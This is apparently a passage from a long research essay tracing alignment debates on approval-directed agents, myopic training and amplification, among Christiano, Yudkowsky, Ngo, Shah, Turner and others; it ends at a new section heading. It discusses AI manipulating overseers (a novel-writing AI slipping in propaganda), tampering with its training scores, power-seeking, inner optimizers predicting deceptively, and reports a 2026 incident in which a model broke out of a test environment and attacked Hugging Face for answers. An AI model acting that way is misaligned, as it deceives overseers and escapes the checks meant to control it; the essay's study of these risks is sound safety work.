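In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take, and narrow value learners, which take the action the user would prefer. He called all three "act-based" because they work from what the user wants done now, and he credited the name to Yudkowsky.

Christiano argued that even a very rough model of people predicts that they would object to being killed, and this argument applies to all three. He pictured a landscape of possible interpretations of what Hugh wants, with the right one at the centre of a "massive crater" of others that are good enough. In this picture, a machine that starts anywhere in the crater will ask Hugh what to do and won't manipulate him, and his answers will gradually bring it to the centre.

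The argument requires that Hugh can recognize the errors and still has time to correct them. Christiano thought that act-based agents were robust partly because their user's foresight limits them. The user had to be within "striking distance" of the machine, but it would be fine if a person needed a few days to evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds. An AI that made such a decision every ten seconds would make 8,640 a day, and if each took one person three days to evaluate, keeping up would take about 26,000 people. Arthur therefore has to predict nearly all of Hugh's ratings, and its behavior depends heavily on how it predicts the ones Hugh never gives.

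Yudkowsky objected at this point, according to a comment by Christiano. A predictor trained on human judgements might learn the rule that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, which fits most of its training data. But it then has to fill in a meaning for "utility", a prior (the probabilities it starts from) and a decision theory (a rule for turning probabilities and values into choices). If any of these differs from the human version, the action with the highest predicted approval could kill the users.

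An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose Arthur has seen Hugh rate 1,000 errands and has learned this formula:

rating = 0.01 × (minutes saved) + w × (people killed)

Nobody died on any of the errands, so the last term was always zero and every value of w fits the data equally well. If Arthur learns w = 0, it predicts a rating of 0.6 for a route that saves an hour and kills a pedestrian, and 0.2 for a safe route that saves 20 minutes.

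A predictor can get Hugh's decision theory wrong in the same way. Suppose a stranger asks Hugh for his wallet, which is worth 100 units to him, and promises 10¹⁵ units in return. Hugh thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the promise is true. The expected payoff is 1,000 units, so a strict maximizer of expected utility would hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and most people would refuse. But in everyday choices, strictly maximizing expected utility would lead to nearly the same decisions as Hugh's own habits, so a predictor that had seen only those choices could easily confuse the two.

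Christiano was unconvinced, arguing that a forecast that Hugh will approve of his own death is objectively bad and looks comically bad to a human. He thought the remaining question was how far it looks that way only because we are humans predicting other humans. He added that these points didn't totally capture his position. Another commenter, Ryan Carey, doubted that the reassurance would carry over from typical human actions to a machine searching for the best-rated action.

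Christiano's reply seems right about killing. Laws, novels and ordinary conversation all contain evidence about the value of w, so Arthur need not learn it from errands. A language model trained on a large share of human writing gets far more of this evidence than any one person does. The reply also seems right about Pascal's mugging, which people have discussed at length. It is weaker for actions that nobody has judged or written about.

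### Ten barrels

Christiano and Yudkowsky tested the reply on such cases in a long written exchange about "genies". A genie is an AI that carries out short-term orders and leaves humans to work out which orders serve their long-term ends. Yudkowsky thought a cautious genie would be easier to build safely than a machine that had to predict everything its users cared about. For example, he thought a genie could make a burrito with few side effects without knowing what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society.

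Christiano replied with a construction. Take any genie that behaves safely with humans involved. Now build a "pseudo-genie" that consults a human only occasionally, and otherwise predicts what the human would have said and acts on that. He made two claims about it:

- The pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed too.
- If the human behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong.

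(He set aside one exception, in which the AI believes that it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human.)

Yudkowsky mostly accepted the first claim but had a large reservation about the second. He argued that a prediction can be reasonable given the data and still be obviously wrong to a human. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red", and the human is appalled because red is nothing like white. The contents of the barrels stand for parts of human judgement that don't follow from the other parts, so the AI can't work out what is in the tenth from any amount of data about the first nine.

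Something Christiano said in the same exchange partly answers this. He thought a classifier could learn to flag any instruction with even a 1% chance that the human would object vigorously. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating such chances, nine red barrels in a row leave a chance of 1 in 11, or about 9%, that the next is not red. An AI that stopped to ask whenever the chance exceeded 1% would ask about the tenth barrel and keep asking until it had seen 98 red ones. So a predictor that estimates its uncertainty accurately does better here than Yudkowsky's example suggests.

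But the formula assumes that the tenth barrel comes from the same source as the others. An action unlike any that Hugh has judged is more like a barrel from another warehouse, and Arthur has to notice the difference. It may not notice if a simple rule has worked every time so far. Christiano's reply therefore holds for unfamiliar actions only to the extent that Arthur can tell they are unfamiliar. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had a way to guarantee that.

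Yudkowsky also described errors too small for anyone to call bad. Suppose a person would say something important in about one round of instructions out of 100. A predictor that always gives the most likely response will leave it out every time and still be right in 99% of rounds. But if the rounds are independent, a real person would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of saying it at least once in 100 rounds. Arthur could avoid this failure by choosing responses at random in proportion to their probability. Yudkowsky was more worried about the general pattern, a gradual decline over perhaps a million simulated rounds in which no single prediction is clearly wrong.

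Christiano thought most such errors would be harmless. He was concerned with one kind of failure, in which a machine intelligently pursues an alien goal, and he asked why mispredicting a person should lead to that. A machine that misunderstands Hugh will do some things Hugh doesn't want, just as it would if it misunderstood plumbing. Yudkowsky answered that the proposal, as it stood, could still kill you without a prediction error. Hugh might approve of a fatal plan by mistake, and Arthur would be correct to predict his approval.

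Christiano and Yudkowsky could not easily settle this by experiment. Christiano considered it an empirical question which human judgements are hard to learn. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be able to test it, but worried that the test might not come before the answer mattered. If a simple system learned a concept perfectly, he would suspect that the test problems resembled the training problems, a resemblance that would be missing when a far more capable system met new situations.

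### Whether predicting a planner takes a planner

Hugh reaches his considered ratings through hours of thought, and a predictor may have to do similar thinking to match them. The argument so far has left this out by treating Arthur's predictions as if they came from a formula. According to a passage that IssaRice quotes, anything that can predict a person in a room "is using some kind of consequentialist machinery internally", perhaps by modelling the person as a roughly rational agent. The passage adds that if the model is detailed enough, the simulated agents might try to break out of the system.

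Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, discussed this argument with Christiano and others in response to notes of a conversation on act-based and goal-directed systems. The notes also concluded that the builders of such a predictor probably need to understand consequentialist reasoning themselves. One participant replied that people expect to build predictors for many kinds of system without understanding each kind in advance, and it wasn't clear to him why planners should be different.

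In Christiano's reconstruction of the argument, people working on a hard problem choose what to think about next according to what is likely to help, which is consequentialist in a loose sense. Some predictions don't need this kind of reasoning. One suggested cutoff he mentioned is that developers can directly train a system to do anything a human can do in 100 milliseconds. But predicting an intelligent agent is close to a universal example of a task that does need it, so a design that needs only a good predictor of people doesn't make the problem any simpler. If the designers don't build the consequentialist reasoning in, a brute-force search will probably produce it anyway, and then nobody will know how it works.

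Christiano, who had proposed approval-direction, thought this "mostly right". He was conceding most of the cognition claim for any machine that has to predict people on hard questions. MIRI's researchers inferred that they should first work out the correct theory of decision-making, but Christiano still preferred an agent that could start with a wrong one and correct it by deferring to humans. He considered this a central advantage of act-based designs and believed that nobody had given a strong response to it.

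Taylor gave a more detailed argument for worrying about the predictor, paraphrasing Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. Simulating a person's brain would take far too much computation, so a predictor might instead infer what the person is trying to achieve and use its own planning ability to work out how they would do it. If the person answers a complicated mathematical question by breaking it into parts, the predictor may have to do the same, and it will make no progress if it chooses unhelpful parts. She thought the need for planning was clear when the person thinks for two weeks but less clear when they think for a minute, because recognizing familiar patterns might then be enough.

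The participant who had raised the doubt replied that a rough model of a person's thinking would often be enough. He said that much of his own behaviour could be predicted without a model of his whole brain, and that nobody gives a weather forecaster special faculties for weather. Taylor largely agreed that planning could arise through learning without the designers building it in or understanding it. This narrowed the disagreement to whether designers need to understand planning to train a safe predictor.

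She thought a very accurate predictor of Hugh would be safe, at least if Hugh is, because it would give Hugh's answers, but a moderately accurate one might not be. It might be excellent at planning but mediocre at working out what Hugh wants. Its plans would be right throughout training, where the goals are familiar, but on some new problem it would give a highly competent plan for the wrong objective. Her extreme case was a predictor containing a utility maximizer that predicts correctly only when doing so serves its interests. This is an early form of the motive claim, which she offered as a possibility, without arguing that training would favour it. She also said that she was not completely convinced by the argument she was defending.

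The group briefly considered how to catch systematic errors. One approach is to train many predictors and hope that one of them is free of any given fault. If predictors can differ in N independent yes-or-no features, covering every combination takes 2ᴺ predictors, or 1,024 when N is 10. Correcting a single predictor one feature at a time means considering only 10 changes, but it requires data on which the faulty and corrected versions disagree. One participant added that having the wrong decision theory was a really mild way to fail, and that a design that couldn't cope with it had no hope against malignant failures.

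The same disagreement appears in the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*. A critic objects that the examples all start with an advanced consequentialist locked in a box and told to make good predictions, whereas in practice people fit a model to past observations and extrapolate. The reply is that the best-fitting model is likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are general in a way that collections of heuristics are not. This is plausible for a predictor that must handle every kind of problem, but much less so for one that rates errands. It is also unclear from the reply how general a system has to be before heuristics stop being enough.

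### What it takes to copy a person

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of Christiano's plans for amplification, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky found one idea in the plans very promising. If a machine copied a person exactly, its actions would have the properties of that person's actions and no others. Training a machine on a score doesn't guarantee this. If designers score programs by whether they solve Rubik's cubes, the winning program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals. The score shows that the program solves cubes, but not that it does nothing else. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem.

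Copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. In Yudkowsky's example, a Go program that could beat Shusaku, a celebrated nineteenth-century player, is easier to build than one that plays so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A machine that could predict Hugh perfectly would probably be more capable than Hugh, and its makers would need some way to trust it before they could use it to make anything safe.

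Whether an inexact copy keeps the benefit depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would have been fairly comfortable with a machine that behaved exactly like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent. He would have had no confidence in one that was merely indistinguishable from a human in conversation, since it could have any harmful property that people can't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped to have a more capable overseer examine the machine's reasoning and recognize harmful side effects, and to search separately for situations in which the machine might behave badly. He considered both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

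They also discussed training a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one would be faithful, and using real human answers to eliminate the others. Yudkowsky estimated how many answers this would take. If an unfaithful predictor moves 0.0001% of its probability from genuine answers to harmful ones, each real answer multiplies the odds on that predictor by only 0.999999. After a million answers, the odds are still about 37% of what they were. Reducing them a thousandfold takes about 7 million answers, and a millionfold about 14 million, with each answer requiring a day of someone's thought. Christiano guessed that a better method would need only a small, fixed number of answers for each bad predictor, but he had become pessimistic about large ensembles for other reasons.

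Yudkowsky's remaining objection concerned the overseer, Hugh, whose judgement under amplification comes from a great many limited workers, each with a small piece of the problem. Yudkowsky asked how workers who could learn algebra in a day, and who stopped after a day, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they did it by following instructions that none of them understood, their good intentions would not influence the result. In *Implicit consequentialism*, the machine's goals were safe because they all came from the user's head, but under amplification the plan might not be in anyone's head. Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can carry out harmful optimization, and that the scheme works only if it adds capability without adding harmful optimization. He believed that people could split up difficult thinking in a way that met this condition, and proposed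 finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

### Which errors someone would notice

By 2018 both sides accepted that an approval-directed system would contain optimization somewhere. The danger depends on whether anyone would notice an error in the part of the system that does the optimizing.

Hugh's own errors are fairly easy to see as long as he can follow what is going on. He approves of something, sees the result and changes his mind. His errors become hard to see when he consists of thousands of workers who each see one piece, or when the harm comes long after the approval.

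Comparing a prediction with what Hugh actually says reveals errors in the predictor. Suppose Hugh checks a random 1% of Arthur's predictions before Arthur acts on them. If Arthur makes the same mistake 300 times, Hugh has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching it at least once. If Arthur makes a mistake only once, Hugh has a 1% chance of catching it. Random checks therefore work well for repeated mistakes, but Arthur has to recognize when it should ask Hugh before taking a single irreversible action, because a random check would probably miss it.

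If training has produced a search with the wrong aim, more checks of the same kind don't help much, because the search can give Hugh's answer in every case he checks.

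## 2020: The argument that approval and reward train the same agent

Limiting what Arthur's training rewards might keep it from developing an unwanted aim. If the score for an action never depends on anything that happens later, training doesn't directly reward long-term planning, so Arthur might not learn to do it. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against relying on this. He thought the restriction would make capable agents much harder to train, and he couldn't find a clear gain in safety to justify the added difficulty. Part of his argument is a short piece of algebra that converts any set of approval ratings into rewards that train the same agent.

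In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Ordinary training also credits an action for later rewards, but multiplies them by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. Ngo defines myopic training as the case where γ = 0, so later rewards don't count.

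If training scored each move by its immediate reward alone, a chess program rewarded only for checkmate would learn just how to play the last move. To teach it more, the score has to include someone's estimate of what the action will lead to many steps later. Seeing the next state adds little to an estimate that far ahead, so Ngo lets the score depend only on the situation and the action, which makes it the approval function, M(s,a).

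His definition is broad enough to include an agent that imitates Hugh and scores lower the further it departs from what he would have done. It counts an agent's thoughts as part of its action, so Hugh can rate those too. It also covers debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. The final verdict rewards arguments from many turns earlier, but neither system is rewarded for its effects on the outside world.

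### Turning approval into reward

The Q-function, Q*(s,a), is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies this equation:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q*(s′,a′)

Here s′ is the state that the action leads to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best thing the agent can do next. (If chance affects where the action leads, the last term is an average.)

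Now suppose that Hugh's ratings already exist, and look for a reward that has them as its Q-function. Putting M in place of Q* and rearranging gives:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

This works for any ratings. An agent that maximizes its total reward takes the action with the highest Q-value, which is now the action Hugh rates highest. So if training goes perfectly, ordinary training on R and myopic training on M produce the same behaviour.

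For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and Arthur must choose between two actions. Hugh rates action a at 5, and it leads to a final state where the best action is rated 2. He rates action b at 3, and it leads to a final state where the best action is rated 6. Nothing follows a final state, so the reward for an action there is its rating.

| Action | Hugh's rating | Best rating in the next state | Equivalent reward | Total reward | Total if an agent adds up ratings |
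|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 2 | 5 − 0.9 × 2 = 3.2 | 3.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8 |
| b | 3 | 6 | 3 − 0.9 × 6 = −2.4 | −2.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 3 | 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4 |

The reward agent values the two actions at 5 and 3, as Hugh does, and takes a. An agent that adds up Hugh's ratings takes b, accepting a lower rating now to reach a state where approval is easy to get. The equivalent reward removes that incentive by subtracting 5.4 for moving to the better state, and the best action there adds back only that amount.

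Over a longer run, the amounts added and subtracted cancel at every step. The total reward is Hugh's rating of the first action, minus the discounted amount by which each later action falls short of the best one available. Later actions can therefore lower the total but never raise it. The false memory in Christiano's robot raised the total only when approvals were simply added up, as in the last column of the table.

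Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) proved a closely related theorem in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If the best available reward in every state is 0, an agent that always takes the highest immediate reward does best in the long run, whatever the discount factor. Subtracting the best rating in each state from all the ratings there puts any set of ratings in this form. In the example, a then scores 0, b scores −2, and the best action in either last state scores 0, so adding up the scores no longer favours b. When Knox and colleagues made this subtraction in 90 small grid worlds, agents that added up the scores performed the same as agents that took the best score at each step.

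Without the subtraction, small errors in learned scores can lead an agent that adds them up to make serious mistakes. Suppose that finishing a task scores 0.3, while waiting scores 0.1 and leaves the agent where it was. An agent that takes the best score at each step finishes, but one that adds up scores without discounting them waits forever. If every way of continuing has a negative score, the adding agent stops as soon as it can, even when the task requires it to continue. In 1,080 runs, the two kinds of agent performed differently 75 times, and 73 of those differences were in the direction this account predicts. The existence of an equivalent reward therefore doesn't make it safe to feed approval ratings to an ordinary reinforcement learner, because the plain ratings are usually a different reward.

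Ngo's main conclusion from the algebra was that setting γ to 0 doesn't remove the benefit of long-term planning if the ratings themselves depend on the long term. If Hugh could rate every chess move by its exact chance of leading to a win, a program trained on his ratings and a program trained on wins would both have to work out which move gives the best chance, and looking ahead would help both equally. The argument supports the cognition claim, though not the motive claim, for agents whose overseers rate actions by their distant results.

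Ngo distinguished myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the agent itself doesn't choose actions for their later consequences. He thought myopic cognition might be valuable but that nobody had specified it well, though other researchers were trying to. He also saw no reason why ordinary training couldn't produce it as well as myopic training could.

Calculating R requires finding the best-rated action in the next state, which is difficult when the possible actions form a continuous range, such as every angle of a steering wheel. Ngo expected that a near equivalent would usually be good enough. Shah asked why anyone would want to convert, since the agent can learn directly from a rating how good its action was, but with the equivalent reward it has to work this out from later rewards. Ngo agreed that myopic training would do better if the conversion were this trivial. He wanted rewards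 because they would let the overseer add something new after seeing the results.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

Alex Turner, who was studying when optimal agents seek power, replied that the equivalence argument would also apply to agents with no instrumental subgoals. For example, an agent could have a fixed random number between 0 and 1 for every action in every situation, and always take the action with the highest number. Ngo's formula gives a reward for which this behaviour is optimal. If having an equivalent reward were enough to give an agent instrumental subgoals, this agent would have them, but it only takes arbitrary actions. Turner accepted that for most reward functions, optimal behaviour seeks power. But every behaviour is optimal for some reward, and most behaviours don't seek power, so we can infer very little from the fact that an agent has an equivalent reward.

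Turner also pointed out that the equivalent reward need not measure outcomes. Suppose a salesman can either be honest or lie, and the customer buys the same car in the same mood either way. Hugh rates honesty at 5 and the lie at 1. No reward that depends only on outcomes can reproduce those ratings. Ngo's formula can, but only because it includes Hugh's opinion of the action as a term. Calling such an agent a reward maximizer is correct, but that doesn't make it a consequentialist in the sense that worries safety researchers.

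Turner seems right about this. The algebra shows that a discount factor of 0 is no safeguard by itself, but Ngo needed a further premise to show that approval-trained agents are dangerous. That premise was about how overseers arrive at their ratings, and most of the later discussion was about it.

Shah had made a similar point in 2018 about coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences will throw away things it values. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, have the same fruit and three pennies less. An agent that avoids all such losses acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, and some people inferred that any superintelligent machine would pursue goals. Shah replied that one can assign a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does in each possible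 history and 0 to everything else. With that utility function, even a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer, so coherence alone doesn't show that an agent cares about outcomes.

Grace (2021) objected in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an argument can show goals are more likely without proving that an agent must have them. In her example, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then switches to an evening-only membership for $6, which is no better than what it had for $5. An observer could say the assistant wanted this exact sequence. But if it prefers having money to not having it, it has a reason to change, and Grace guessed that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed.

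In the comments on *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace and Shah mostly agreed. They thought that pressure toward coherence may turn weak goals into strong ones, but that it doesn't show that an intelligent system has goals to start with. Neither knew how powerful the pressure is. Ngo doubted that the terms were clear enough for the question to have an answer. He compared utility to a video game character's health points, which have some relation to real health but don't help anyone design an artificial liver. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the theorems that these arguments rely on.

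Yudkowsky thought Shah had missed the practical point that training in an environment that grades later outcomes will weed out agents that go round in circles. He cited an incident from July 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recounts. During a cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers on its servers. Another commenter replied that the argument then depends on how developers train their systems, not on coherence alone. Myopic training on foresight approval does not directly grade outcomes in the way Yudkowsky describes, so if such an agent learns to steer towards outcomes, the pressure to do so has to come through Hugh's ratings.

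### What the overseer gives up

Ngo thought the greatest drawback of myopic training was that Hugh has to judge actions before seeing what they lead to. The developers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, needed only a simple rule for deciding who had won, and the program learned which moves had helped. To train it myopically, they would have had to know how good each move was, which Ngo estimated would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. In general, the overseer has to understand every method before the agent can learn it, so the overseer must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more.

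Suppose Arthur sends an email. Under myopic training, Hugh has to decide at once whether the email was good. Under ordinary training, he can give it a 0 and reward Arthur next week if a friendly reply arrives. The training algorithm then assigns some of the credit to the email. Ngo made the same point about speeches, which are easier to judge from the audience's reaction than from a draft, and about ideas for new companies.

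Shah answered that somebody has to predict long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years before giving feedback on one action. If the agent makes the prediction, people have to trust it to choose what they would consider good, and he knew of no way to establish that trust. He therefore preferred that the human make the prediction, with help from the agent. Ngo granted that plans lasting years or decades require foresight under any kind of training. But he expected most training to take place in simulation, where consequences are easy to play out, and thought that a deployed agent could still receive rewards for what it had done a week or a month before. He added that if assigning credit over long periods proved a serious bottleneck for reinforcement learning, he would view myopic training more favorably.

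Shah also denied that the overseer has to judge each action before seeing its results. Hugh could wait until the end of a run, review everything that happened, and rate each action separately. Training would still reinforce each action only by its own rating. Ngo called this arrangement, which amounts to hindsight approval, "semi-myopia". He thought it worth exploring, and researchers later tested it in experiments. But he argued that it gives up much of the protection. If Arthur takes ten actions that together trick Hugh into thinking the final result is wonderful, Hugh will look back, see that all ten contributed, and rate them all highly. Ordinary training with a large reward at the end would have the same effect, because the algorithm would pass credit back to the ten actions just as Hugh did.

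Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over ten actions shouldn't let the run continue for ten actions before rating them. That solution brings back Ngo's first complaint, because looking further ahead helps Hugh judge the email but also makes it easier for Arthur to deceive him.

### Foresight good enough to be manipulated

Ngo thought that foresight approval doesn't rule out manipulation if the agent is capable enough to be useful. The argument that it does is that Arthur gets its rating before its scheme has had any effect on Hugh, so the scheme can't improve the rating. Ngo disputed this with the example of an AI that writes novels.

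The overseer wants a bestseller but lets the AI write only one paragraph at a time, assuming that a single paragraph can't manipulate anyone. The AI plans a good novel that also contains a lot of pro-AI propaganda, and submits the first paragraph. To judge the opening, the overseer has to predict how the book will continue, and in doing so comes across the propaganda. This sways the overseer slightly, so the opening gets a higher rating, and training strengthens whatever process in the AI produced the plan.

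To judge how the propaganda would affect readers, the overseer has to predict what it says in some detail. Ngo asked how an overseer who predicted only that there would be propaganda could know that it wasn't part of what would make the book sell. If the overseer can't predict such details, the AI gets no credit for plans that depend on them, and many useful plans do. For example, an AI building a rocket will never earn a good rating for making a particular type of bolt unless the overseer can see what the bolt is for months before anyone fits it.

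Ngo therefore argued that an overseer with enough foresight to train an agent that can compete with one trained on results would probably also have enough to recreate the manipulation. The exception would be an overseer who can foresee engineering details, such as the bolts, but not the persuasion. Ngo didn't rule this out, but thought it unlikely because engineering generally depends on exact details more than persuasion does.

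His comparison doesn't settle the question. A rough prediction of a pamphlet could still persuade Hugh if its argument is persuasive in summary, but it might not if the pamphlet relies on its wording or timing, or on wearing the reader down. Hugh can also predict how a text will affect other readers without being moved by it himself, as advertising agencies do. But he has to know which predictions to distrust, and if he could always tell, he wouldn't have needed the protection of myopic training. The dilemma is a good reason to doubt that foresight approval prevents all manipulation, but how much it prevents is an empirical question, and Ngo had no data on it.

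Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out an exception. In one version of amplification, the AI's score depends only on how closely its output matches what the overseer would have produced. The overseer never evaluates the AI's output, so they never have to imagine its consequences. Propaganda that the overseer would not have written would lower the score. Ngo called this a reasonable point in theory, but he didn't expect imitation to compete with other ways of training a superhuman system.

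The two kinds of training clearly differ when an agent can tamper with the training process. The equivalence assumes that the agent can't interfere with its own scores. If it can overwrite them with high numbers, but only at certain moments, ordinary training teaches it to seek out those moments, while myopic training teaches it only to overwrite the scores when such a moment happens to arise. Ngo accepted this difference but doubted that it would matter, because even basic precautions would make the training code hard to reach, and an agent exploring at random wouldn't stumble on a way in. He thought an agent that did tamper would probably already have wanted to, and that the main task is to keep that intention from forming. He described this part of his argument as very speculative. It also doesn't apply to an agent that finds loopholes by experimenting deliberately.

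### Small errors

Shah accepted that perfect approval can be turned into perfect reward, at least when there are few possible actions, and that if people could specify rewards correctly, having them give approval instead would be a serious handicap. He also agreed that myopic training need not lead to myopic cognition, and that in a generally intelligent system it probably wouldn't. But he argued that small errors in a reward can let catastrophic behaviour earn a high reward, while small errors in approval rarely lead to catastrophic behaviour being approved.

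He was talking about which behaviour the feedback favours, not what an agent might come to want during training. If he is right, this is still a substantial advantage, because nobody expects the feedback to be perfect.

To see how the difference could arise, suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for each step of useful work, so that with γ = 0.9 a lifetime of work is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. In one corner, a faulty sensor gives it 3 per step for doing nothing, so staying there is worth 30. If the corner is two steps away and the robot earns nothing on the way, going there is worth 0.9² × 30 = 24.3, so a robot that maximizes total reward goes to the corner and stays. It would do the same from as far as ten steps away, so one faulty sensor changes its behaviour across a large part of the building.

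Now suppose that Hugh rates the robot's actions and mistakenly gives every action in the same corner 2 points too many. His ratings elsewhere are correct, so he gives a low rating to walking to the empty corner, and the robot keeps working. If it does end up in the corner, the mistake still doesn't change what it does, because raising all the ratings equally leaves the right action rated highest.

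Shah's example was a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to go round in circles collecting points. A human judging each action would have disapproved of the circling. But Shah acknowledged that a human giving rewards would also have stopped it, so the example mostly shows the advantage of a person over an automatic score. Shah also claimed that people are better at giving approval than rewards, since they aren't used to thinking in terms of rewards. Ngo thought this might be true for tasks where everyone knows what the agent should do, but thought it false for agents that have to come up with their own strategies.

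The warehouse example also assumes that Hugh's mistake stays in the corner. If he instead reads the faulty sensor himself and rates each action by adding up the rewards he expects to follow, he will rate walking to the corner at 24.3 and working at 10. A perfectly myopic robot will then walk there. The same sensor error now affects Hugh's ratings in every place from which the robot can reach the corner. Ngo said something similar about small errors in general. One false belief can produce many wrong ratings, so the number of wrong ratings doesn't measure the size of the mistake.

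Abram Demski thought this was the important part of the disagreement. He suggested that if Shah's claim is the reason to want myopic training, the term should refer to training for which the claim is true. A discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee that, because an agent trained one step at a time to copy a far-sighted reward maximizer has a discount factor of 0 and makes all the maximizer's mistakes.

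Demski gave HCH, an idealized tree of humans who consult copies of the same arrangement, as a case where the spread of errors matters. Small errors in the final answers do little harm if each has a separate cause. But if one part of the tree reaches a wrong conclusion about human values and many other parts rely on it, the error affects many answers, much as a faulty reward affects everything a reward maximizer does. He didn't know how to turn this idea into a definition.

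Shah's argument therefore holds for isolated errors, such as an occasional careless rating, but it is much weaker for errors in the forecasts or values that Hugh uses in every rating.

### How people judge actions

Ngo proposed a berry-collecting robot as an example. Everyone agreed that rewarding a capable robot for each berry would give it instrumental subgoals, such as acquiring land and machinery. Ngo then asked about a simple approval function in which Hugh approves of an action to the extent that he expects it to lead to more berries. If Hugh forecasts well, he will approve of acquiring land and machinery too, and the robot will learn to do it. Ngo wrote that it is "no virtue of approval functions that most of them are safe" if the safe ones don't specify the behaviour people want.

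Shah replied that when Hugh sees the robot trying to take over the world to collect berries, he will disapprove, and the robot will stop. Ngo answered that Hugh could just as well punish the attempt with a negative reward, provided he is equally able to notice it. Both replies depend on Hugh noticing the attempt, so neither shows that one kind of feedback is safer. The defaults still differ, because someone has to think of prohibiting a takeover when the robot is rewarded for berries, whereas a robot trained on approval will not attempt one unless someone rates it highly.

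Turner thought this difference mattered. He compared rewarding an agent for a slightly wrong concept of "Turner has a fun day" with having it take actions that he thinks will lead to a fun day. The first approach could end in a takeover and a miserable day. The second could only end that way if many separate judgements all favoured steps of the same dangerous plan. He thought the second kind of agent might manipulate him in the short term but probably wouldn't seek power over a long period.

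Ngo denied that the judgements are separate, since Hugh makes all of them with the same forecasts and the same idea of a fun day. Suppose a plan has ten steps and Hugh has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each one. The chance that he approves all ten is one in ten billion if his errors are independent, but one in ten if they all come from a single mistaken belief that he has a 10% chance of holding. For most plans the chance is presumably somewhere in between, and for a plan designed to exploit Hugh's beliefs it would be near one in ten. Turner also objected that manipulating an overseer isn't the same as seeking power. Ngo replied that power helps an agent reach almost any state that Hugh values, so an overseer who rates actions by where they lead will often reward gaining it.

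Shah eventually identified the main disagreement as whether people can approve of actions without estimating how good the consequences are. He thought they usually do. In his experience, people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they face something new. Most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he doubted that they reach that judgment by comparing outcomes. Ngo thought that people naturally think in terms of outcomes, and that they have little else to go on when judging a new strategy, because nobody yet knows the value of the individual actions.

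Knox and colleagues provide some evidence on this. Developers often train AI systems on people's preferences between two short clips of behaviour, and usually assume that people compare the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a clip leaves the agent. In their example, the agent takes two steps and loses 2 points in each clip, but in one it follows the best route, while in the other it ends up 4 points worse off than it could have been. They expect readers to prefer the first, and their earlier work found that a model of this kind fits real human preferences better. On this account, people who judge a step are already forecasting what it makes possible later, much as Ngo supposed. But these tasks have an obvious goal, and the result doesn't show that people judge a lie or a theft in the same way.

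The same paper interprets how developers had trained ChatGPT and similar systems by 2023. They scored each reply separately and gave it no credit for how the conversation went afterwards, which is the same as setting γ to 0 between replies. Knox and colleagues call this decision unexplained if the scores are rewards, but it makes sense if raters were already judging how good each reply was as a next move. The training was myopic in that respect, so any concern these systems had for the later course of a conversation would have had to come from the raters' foresight or from elsewhere in training.

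Shah's examples are strongest where the judgement is a prohibition. People can condemn a theft without forecasting anything, and an overseer who did so consistently would break the equivalence between approval and the pursuit of good outcomes in the cases where that equivalence is most dangerous. But prohibitions aren't enough for an agent to choose which experiment to run next. Ngo suggested that Hugh could instead learn to recognize and reward good steps of reasoning without asking where they lead, which resembles Christiano's 2014 proposal to rate an agent's internal steps. Ngo thought this would be very hard, and that anyone defending myopic training had to show how to do it.

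Shah accepted that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than itself will probably have to focus on consequences, and that myopic training then offers little if any advantage. He hoped that amplification or debate would keep the overseer more capable than the agent. The agent could still be superhuman and find strategies that surprised people, as long as the overseer would also have found them with enough time. Ngo said that he too had been assuming a more intelligent overseer, and still expected it to rate actions by their results. Whether it would do so depends on how an amplified overseer actually thinks about a question, which he left for later.

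## 2019 to 2021: Attempts to define an agent that ignores later consequences

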